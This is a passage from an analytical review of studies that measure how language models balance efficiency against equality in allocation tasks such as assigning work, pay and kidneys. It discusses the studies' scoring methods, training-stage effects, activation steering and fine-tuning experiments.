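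| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.5 | 28.1 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning (worst model) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: choose among those with the highest returns so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation. The models did allocate work unequally. Even Kimi K2, which had the highest fairness score of the 20, was less equal than random choice. The prompt tells the mayor to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", so the inequality can't be due to the prompt leaving fairness out.

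A utilitarian mayor would get high returns, but these models did not. Hunyuan-TurboS had the highest return of the models, 69.5, which is a little over half of what the rule of favouring members with high returns achieved. GPT-5 gave up 77% of the difference in fairness between the equal rule and the efficient rule, but gained only 6% of the difference in return. Grok 4 did worse than the equal rule on both fairness and return, which no weighting of efficiency against equality would justify.

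Some models seem to have relied too heavily on members' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, which the prompt lists. The number of tasks Grok 4 gave each member had a correlation of 0.88 with those scores and only 0.26 with the member's actual return. For DeepSeek-V3, the correlations were 0.56 with the scores and 0.76 with the return. Assigning tasks by test scores can create a lot of inequality without much benefit to the project.

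The measure of return may also make this strategy look worse than it is. Suppose one member solves half of their tasks at a cost of 1 each, and another solves 90% at a cost of 3 each. The first returns 0.5 solved tasks per unit of cost and the second 0.3. A mayor who wanted to solve as many tasks as possible would do better to choose the second member, but that choice would lower the return. A low return therefore doesn't prove that a mayor didn't care how many tasks were solved.

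We also can't tell from the overall score whether a model prefers efficiency or manages the task poorly. Shi and colleagues multiply fairness by return to penalise one-sided strategies, but the two most one-sided rules in the table outscored all 20 models, and random choice outscored 15 of them. We would need a separate test of whether each model could maximise returns or equalise work when told to do only that.

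The models may also not have regarded the members as people with a claim to equal treatment. The prompt describes one of the test scores as a measure of "the model's ability" to follow instructions. A model acting as mayor could infer from this that the members are AI systems, and might then care less about who earns a commission.

### Threats, rewards and shorter answers

Shi and colleagues then added messages favouring equality to the prompts of the five models with the highest overall scores and the five with the lowest. The table gives the average changes.

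| Message | Change in fairness | Change in return |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for distributing work equally | +0.08 | −7.3 |
| A penalty for high inequality | +0.08 | −6.3 |
| Evidence and an appeal to accepted standards | +0.03 | −2.7 |
| Fairness presented as a value of the mayor's own | +0.02 | −1.0 |

A rise of 0.08 is about as large as the effect of admitting one more of the 12 members to a group that shares the work evenly. Claude Sonnet 4 responded most, with a rise of 0.23 under the threat of a penalty and a fall of 17.9 in its return. (The published figures show DeepSeek-V3.1 becoming less equal when offered a reward. But they fit its overall score only if they are Gini coefficients, in which case it became more equal.)

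Choices shift between efficiency and equality, but this is poor evidence that the models switch as people do. Rewards and penalties change what the mayor stands to gain. The other two messages mainly test whether the model does what it is told, as do the instructions to apply a moral theory in the trolley experiments.

In another test, the researchers allowed nine models to write only a one-sentence justification before choosing each assignment, and inequality rose in eight of them. DeepSeek-V3's fairness score fell from 0.59 to 0.42. Shi and colleagues interpret this to mean that models become more utilitarian when they think less. The results support only part of that claim, because returns rose in five models and fell in four. Hunyuan-TurboS's allocation became much more unequal while its return fell from 69 to 47.

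A limit on explanation length is irrelevant to who should get work, so these shifts are artefacts. The conference version, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), still lists persuasion among the main findings in its abstract but no longer mentions the length limits.

### Three scores for one trade-off

Fish and colleagues' test checks whether a model can pursue each of two conflicting goals, maximising a company's revenue and minimising differences in its workers' total pay. The prompt includes both goals but gives no instructions on how to weigh them. In each of 30 rounds, the model assigns one task to each of four workers, who generate 1, 7, 13 and 19 units of revenue per unit of work. Equalising pay costs the company roughly 30% of its maximum revenue. The researchers generated 18 random sets of tasks and gave every model the same ones.

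Total pay is the same however the model assigns the tasks, because each task is done by a worker who earns its full price. Efficiency therefore benefits the company and not the workers as a group, unlike in the kidney and ventilator problems, where the extra benefit goes to patients. Equal pay is also the best possible outcome for the worst-paid worker, so the test can't distinguish equality from maximin.

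The *litmus score* measures where the final allocation falls between the one with the most equal pay (0) and the one with the most revenue (1). If the equal-pay allocation brings in 70 and the maximum is 100, an allocation on the line between the two that brings in 79 scores 0.3.

Fish and colleagues calculate the *competency score* from separate runs in which the prompt gives only one goal. The score is the average of two measures: the share of the maximum revenue the model achieves when told to maximise revenue, and the share of the possible inequality it avoids when told to pay everybody equally.

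The *reliability score* is 1 minus the standard deviation of the litmus scores across the 18 runs.

The competency score is needed to distinguish an allocator that aims for equal pay from one that assigns tasks at random. Random assignment would give every worker a similar mix of large and small tasks, so pay would be fairly even and revenue would be close to what equal pay brings in. A rough calculation from the published settings gives random assignment a litmus score of about 0.05 and a reliability score of about 0.92, which together would suggest a strong and consistent preference for equal pay. Only its competency score, about 0.74, would reveal that it had no goal. By comparison, simple rules that always aim for revenue or for equal pay average 94% and 97% on their respective goals.

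The reliability score helps detect a different problem, which is that an average can hide large differences between runs. Claude Opus 4.1 has an average litmus score of 0.19, but Fish and colleagues found that every one of its runs scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8. Those figures would fit a model that aimed almost entirely for revenue in about three of the 18 runs and for equal pay in the rest. In that case, the model never followed the compromise leaning towards equality that its average suggests.

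| Model | Version | Litmus (0 = equality, 1 = efficiency) | Competency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
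| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
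| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 2025 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Fifteen of the 16 models had litmus scores below 0.35, so they gave up most of the available extra revenue to keep pay even. Gemini 3 Pro Preview is the exception, and its high competency and reliability scores make it unlikely that confusion or chance explains the difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro's litmus score means very little because its competency is about what random assignment would achieve.

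Some models have near-perfect reliability partly because their average scores are close to 0. Scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.01 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.10, so Claude Opus 4.5's reliability could hardly have been lower than 0.90. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.19, which allows a standard deviation of up to about 0.39, and its standard deviation was 0.35.

Newer models were not consistently more egalitarian or more efficient. OpenAI's scores rose with GPT-5, Google's fell and then rose sharply, and the newest Claude model was the most egalitarian in its family. The models' reasoning settings also differed. Gemini 3 Pro Preview defaulted to high reasoning and GPT-5 to medium, while Claude models from Sonnet 4 onwards ran with extended thinking off. Some of the differences between models may therefore come from how much they reasoned rather than how their developers trained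 them.

### A link with political slant

To check whether the litmus score predicts anything outside the test, Fish and colleagues compared it with results from a study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, in which people in the US judged the political slant of models' answers. All the models seemed to lean towards the Democratic Party, and the lean was stronger for developers whose models favoured equality more in the pay test.

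That comparison has only four data points, one each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so even a perfect match in their order would have a 1 in 24 chance of arising at random. Judging by the version dates, Google's only model from before the slant study's cut-off in May 2025 is Gemini 1.5 Pro. If so, Google's data point, which shows the strongest preference for efficiency of the four, is based only on the one model that failed the competence check.

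A second comparison avoids that problem. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its GPT-5 models showed less political bias than their predecessors. In the pay test, the GPT-5 models scored 0.21 and 0.23, while the three earlier OpenAI models scored 0.07 or less. This is consistent with a link between lower political bias and higher scores, but the two generations can differ in many other ways. Fish and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary.

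### Levels without a human comparison

Neither study had human participants, so they don't show whether people in charge of the four workers would have given up nearly all of the 30%, as GPT-4.1 did, or only a small part of it. The studies also didn't present the same allocation in different moral settings, so they don't show whether a model that equalises pay in an ordinary company would stop doing so if the company were making ventilators in an epidemic.

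GPT-4.1 took part in both studies. It equalised the workers' pay almost completely, but as mayor it distributed work about as unequally as if it had divided everything among six of the 12 members. This difference is not clear evidence of switching between equity and efficiency, because the payoffs and goals also differed. The mayor has to pay for a second attempt if a weak member fails, whereas an unproductive worker always finishes the task. The mayor's prompt asks for fairness, which could mean rewarding good work, while the company's prompt specifically asks for small differences in pay.

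Fish and colleagues use litmus scores to compare models with one another, and they don't conclude from Gemini 3 Pro Preview's score of 0.69 that it would favour efficiency in every context. They used a single wording for the pay test and tested sensitivity to the prompt only in a companion task about patience, where adding one of 36 names for the user hardly changed the scores.

The litmus score is more informative than a choice between two options, because the model can settle anywhere between equal pay and maximum revenue. But equality costs about 30% of revenue in every run, so the score does not give an indifference point. The patience task comes closer to giving one. It offers the model $100 now or a larger sum later, varies the larger sum, and estimates the interest rate that best explains the model's choices. That rate is 4.9% a year for GPT-5 and 11.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

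Researchers could do the same for equality. *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation* (Becquey, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of estimating a chooser's trade-off from relatively few comparisons, using a family of rules that includes both maximising the average and maximin. In the pay test, the simplest change would be to make the workers' productivities more alike. If they ranged from 1 to 2 instead of from 1 to 19, equal pay would cost the company about 14% of its maximum revenue instead of about 31%. A model that equalised pay at the 14% loss but favoured revenue at the 31% loss would have an indifference point somewhere between the two.

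## What training contributes

A model may equalise pay in one setting and favour revenue in another for several reasons. Its training text may have included the experiment, or only many arguments about similar cases. Post-training may have rewarded one kind of answer. Or the model may have been searching for the same division in both settings and failed to find it in one. Researchers can distinguish these explanations with further tests.

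| Possible source of the shift | Test | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised experiments | Change the payoffs and the cover story but keep the morally relevant feature | The shift disappears |
| Patterns in human text | Give the task to the model before post-training | The shift is already there |
| Post-training | Compare the pretrained and chat versions of one model | The chat version shifts and the pretrained version doesn't, or the size differs |
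| Weak calculation | State a single goal, such as finding the equal division | The model often can't find it |

No single test is enough. Pretraining text probably includes published experiments, so a shift in the pretrained model could come from general patterns or from one memorised paper. Only a new cover story can distinguish between these explanations. The calculation test has to cover both contexts because a model may calculate less accurately in one of them. If a model asked to find the equal division succeeds 80% of the time in an everyday story but only 40% of the time in a longer story about a crisis, it will appear to abandon equality in the crisis even if its objective is the same.

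### Recognising a published experiment

In the kidney experiments by Colby and colleagues, people made fewer fully efficient allocations when the patients appeared as two groups. A model could reproduce that shift by recalling the paper. To test for recall, a researcher could change the details and ask about eight livers and 16 patients at two clinics. The new version has to keep the feature that produces the shift in people. Replacing organs with concert tickets, for example, would probably make people favour equal shares regardless of grouping. The researcher should therefore also give the new version to people, to check that their choices still shift.

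Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, had the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B play a dictator game, first with an instruction to be generous and then with an instruction to be selfish. They repeated the comparison with different wordings and with amounts such as $20, $70 and $128, and the contrast between the two instructions remained similar. The model had evidently not just memorised an answer for $100. It could still have memorised a rule that applies to any amount, such as "split the money evenly".

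A better test uses a case where the familiar rule conflicts with the morally relevant feature. Changing the price of giving creates such a case, because splitting the money evenly then no longer equalises the payoffs.

### One model before and after chat training

Cheung and colleagues had found two effects in moral dilemmas, a preference for inaction and a tendency to answer "no". To look for the source, they compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, the chat model, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained further on data from psychology experiments. According to PsyPost, the chat version showed both effects strongly and the other two did not. Cheung and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the effects "likely arise" from training for chatbot use.

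The comparison is good evidence that something after pretraining matters, because the chat model started from the same pretrained weights. Centaur also received further training but did not acquire the strong effects, so the content of the chat training seems to be responsible, rather than further training in general.

Maier told PsyPost that people's ratings of a model's answers are not enough to detect such biases. A rater who sees only one question can't notice that the model would also answer "no" to the opposite question. Each "no" may sound sensible by itself, and training can reward both.

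But the comparison covers only one family of models and a small set of dilemmas. Chat training usually combines several methods, such as imitating example answers and optimising for people's ratings, and the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the difference.

A pretrained model can also seem unbiased because it answers almost at random. If it says "yes" half the time to every question, it will show neither a preference for inaction nor a habit of saying "no". Researchers should check that the model answers easy questions sensibly. This worry applies less to Centaur, which was further trained on people's choices. If the pretrained model had no preference for inaction, it failed to reproduce the moderate preference that people have.

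Other evidence suggests that some context effects arise during pretraining. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* reports preliminary evidence that models can favour options with a high value relative to the alternatives, sometimes at the expense of absolute value, even without fine-tuning or human feedback. Researchers have tested the origin of a range of cognitive biases outside allocation more directly, by taking two pretrained models with different biases and training each on the other's instruction data. They found that pretraining was the main source of these biases.

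### Predicting how people bargain

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, by Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), is the largest comparison of pretrained and chat models that involves dividing money. It covers 120 pairs of models, each a pretrained model and its post-trained version, and 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round, and both get nothing if they never agree. The researchers gave each model the conversation so far, compared the probabilities it assigned to accepting and rejecting the current offer, and correlated the result with what people did.

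The table shows how many pairs each kind of model won. The total varies because the researchers excluded pairs that gave unusable or very poor predictions.

| Human decisions | Pretrained model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, all rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, from the second round | 82 | 4 |
| One-shot games with two options per player | 14 | 57 |
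| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Post-trained models predicted first-round decisions better than base models did, but much worse once the players had a history. Prompting both models to act selfishly or fairly didn't close the gap. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training moves predictions towards behaviour people approve of, which helps when people follow the norm but not when they retaliate against a greedy opponent or return a favour. They also suggest that one-shot games are common in training text, so post-training may reinforce textbook answers to them.

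The result reflects a real context effect, because whether people accept an offer depends on what the other player did earlier. B players in Charness and Rabin's games responded to A's conduct in a similar way. But correlation doesn't measure whether a model shifts by the right amount. Suppose people accept three offers 20%, 50% and 80% of the time. A model that predicts 45%, 50% and 55% correlates perfectly with those rates, although its predictions shift by only 10 points and people's rates shift by 60. A pretrained model could therefore score best in this comparison while greatly underestimating the human shift.

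Shapira and colleagues didn't include dictator games, so it is also unclear what their one-shot results imply for them. In their one-shot games, post-trained models' predictions were closer to the game-theoretic choices for self-interested players, and people's choices were fairly close to those too. In a dictator game, a self-interested player would keep everything, while the socially approved choice is to share. Many chat models give about half. If post-training is the reason, it has moved them towards the approved choice and past what people usually give. We would need to know how much the pretrained models give to tell whether post-training is responsible.

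The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes another large study whose results favour using pretrained models as simulated participants. Centaur matched people much better than the chat models, even on new tasks. Further training helped when it targeted human behaviour but not logical correctness.

### Changing giving from the inside

In Zhang and colleagues' dictator game, Llama gave 49.1% of the money when told to be generous, 22.1% when told to be selfish and 46.4% with neither instruction. The researchers examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes in a series of layers as it turns a prompt into an answer. They used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into features that are easier to interpret, and picked out the 2,048 that differed most consistently between the generous and selfish prompts.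 Researchers can also change activations while a model is running to see whether its choices change.

The researchers then kept the generous prompt but changed the values of some features to those from the selfish prompt. Changing 328 features that are relatively more active in tasks requiring several steps of reasoning reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the 27-point gap between the two prompts. Changing a similar number of features that are more active in quick, associative tasks reduced it by only 1 point, and changing randomly chosen features from the rest of the set reduced it by 0.6 points.

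Next, Zhang and colleagues combined the differences into a single direction, called a steering vector, and added it to the model's activations under a neutral prompt. The model then gave more, and it gave less when they subtracted the vector. The same vector changed choices in other games. In a trust game, where one player decides how much to invest with another, the average investment rose from 16.4% to 43.2% with the vector added and fell to 2.8% with it subtracted. Answers to three trick questions in arithmetic hardly changed, so the vector doesn't simply push the model towards larger numbers.

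These results make it unlikely that the model's giving comes from a memorised answer to one game, but they don't show that the vector represents a preference for efficiency or equality. Zhang and colleagues also varied how much the recipient received for each unit given.

| Recipient gets, per unit given | An equality chooser gives | An efficiency chooser gives | Effect of adding the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
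| 0.25 | 80% | 0% | Gives more |
| 4 | 20% | 100% | Gives more |

In the first row, giving more makes the total smaller, so the vector can't represent efficiency. It might represent equality if the model was giving less than the equal amount in both rows before steering. The simplest interpretation is that it represents generosity, which can conflict with either efficiency or equality.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) provides similar evidence. Steering along an altruism vector raised a model's average gift from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100, more than half. Steering in the opposite direction had weaker and less consistent effects, so selfishness may not simply be the reverse of altruism inside the model. Under very strong steering, the model's choices stopped matching its stated reasoning, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

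A shift in a model's choices can have an internal direction without being morally meaningful. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports such directions for several cognitive biases, including a tendency to choose whichever option comes first. Three models did this in 77% to 79% of opinion questions, compared with about 37% expected by chance. Steering against the directions reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. Huang and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't show whether a bias comes from a stable internal feature or from surface sensitivity to the prompt. But choosing the first option is an artefact even if it has a stable internal basis. The directions may also partly reflect advice in the prompts, since the researchers found them by comparing prompts that encouraged a mental shortcut with prompts that warned against it.

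The same methods could test switching. A researcher could run an everyday story and a crisis story with identical payoffs, then copy the features related to scarcity from the crisis run into the everyday run. If the model moved towards efficiency, its shift would depend at least partly on its representation of scarcity. If copying those for dramatic wording or the order of the options had the same effect, we should suspect an artefact. A clear result would only explain how the trained model produces the shift. To find out when the shift arose, the researcher would have to repeat the test on the pretrained version.

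### Training a model on people's kidney choices

Dickerson and colleagues tried to make models choose more like people by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a small set of examples. They again used McElfresh and colleagues' data, training on 3,960 choices (the first 30 of each person's 40) and testing on the last ten. In one version of the task people had to choose one of the two patients, and in the other they could also choose to flip a coin. The table shows the percentage of test choices in which each model matched the person.

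| | Two patients, before | Two patients, after | With a coin, before | With a coin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3 | 69.3 | 40.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | 73.6 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1 | 72.1 | 41.4 | 56.4 |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6 | – | 66.6 |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6 | – | 64.4 |

Every model improved substantially with fine-tuning. Beforehand, the models chose the lighter drinker less often than people did and the patient with fewer dependents more often, and fine-tuning reduced both differences. All of them also began to choose the coin, which none had done before. But more than 60% of their coin choices were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin.

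These two percentages are weak evidence for Dickerson and colleagues' conclusion that the models still fail to identify when indecision is appropriate, though the conclusion may be true. The prompt describes the patients but not the person choosing, so the model has no information about who is likely to hesitate. Suppose that for each pair, a quarter of people choose the coin, and a model also chooses it a quarter of the time. The model's rate matches the human rate exactly, but 75% of its coin choices fall on people who picked a patient, and it misses 75% of the people who chose the coin. A fairer test would compare how often people and the model choose the coin for each kind of pair.

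This experiment shows that a few thousand examples can change a model's choices, but not where the original choices came from. The same procedure could presumably have taught the models to favour heavy drinkers, but that wouldn't show that their earlier preference for light drinkers was shallow or accidental.

The decision tree learned only from the example choices, but it matched people's kidney allocation choices about as well as the best language model did. Since the examples alone were enough to produce that level of agreement, we can infer little from it about what the language models had learned before fine-tuning. The test pairs were new but came from the same setting as the training pairs, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning can teach switching. To find out, researchers would have to train a model on people's everyday choices and then compare its choices with people's in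 a crisis.

### Can a trained preference be genuine?

People learn their preferences too. Economics students may value efficiency partly because of their studies, but we wouldn't call their choices artefacts for that reason. A doctor who treats the sickest patient first on an ordinary day, but in a disaster first treats the patient most likely to survive, probably learned to do so in training. If a language model learns the same distinction in post-training, we shouldn't dismiss it because it was learned there.

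This objection is correct but incomplete. Training can make a model more or less sensitive to the morally relevant feature, so the important question is whether the shift depends on that feature. Suppose a model moves towards efficiency in a story about an epidemic, and the relevant feature is that many other people are dying. The shift should also appear after an earthquake, and in a report that gives the number of deaths without dramatic language. It should disappear if the story only mentions an epidemic that ended years ago. If the model passes these tests with the same payoffs each time, it hardly matters which stage of training produced the shift.

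*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* proposes instead that we decide whether to keep a bias by how well it performs in the world. This works for risk estimates, which we can later compare with what happened. It is harder to apply to efficiency and equity, because people disagree about which outcome counts as good performance.

The habit of answering "no" fails the test of relevance, but so do some shifts in human choices, such as the effect of showing patients in two groups. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), reasoning models gave more in a dictator game after the researchers induced sadness, a shift in the same direction as the human effect. A model that reproduces these shifts matches human behavior but responds to features that have no bearing on who should get what. Social scientists would want these shifts in simulated participants, but hospitals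 would not want them in a model used to choose patients.

Knowing where a shift comes from can still help researchers choose which cases to test. If post-training rewarded cautious-sounding answers, researchers should look for questions where such an answer conflicts with the outcome the model chooses under another wording, as in the reversed questions about the injured deer.
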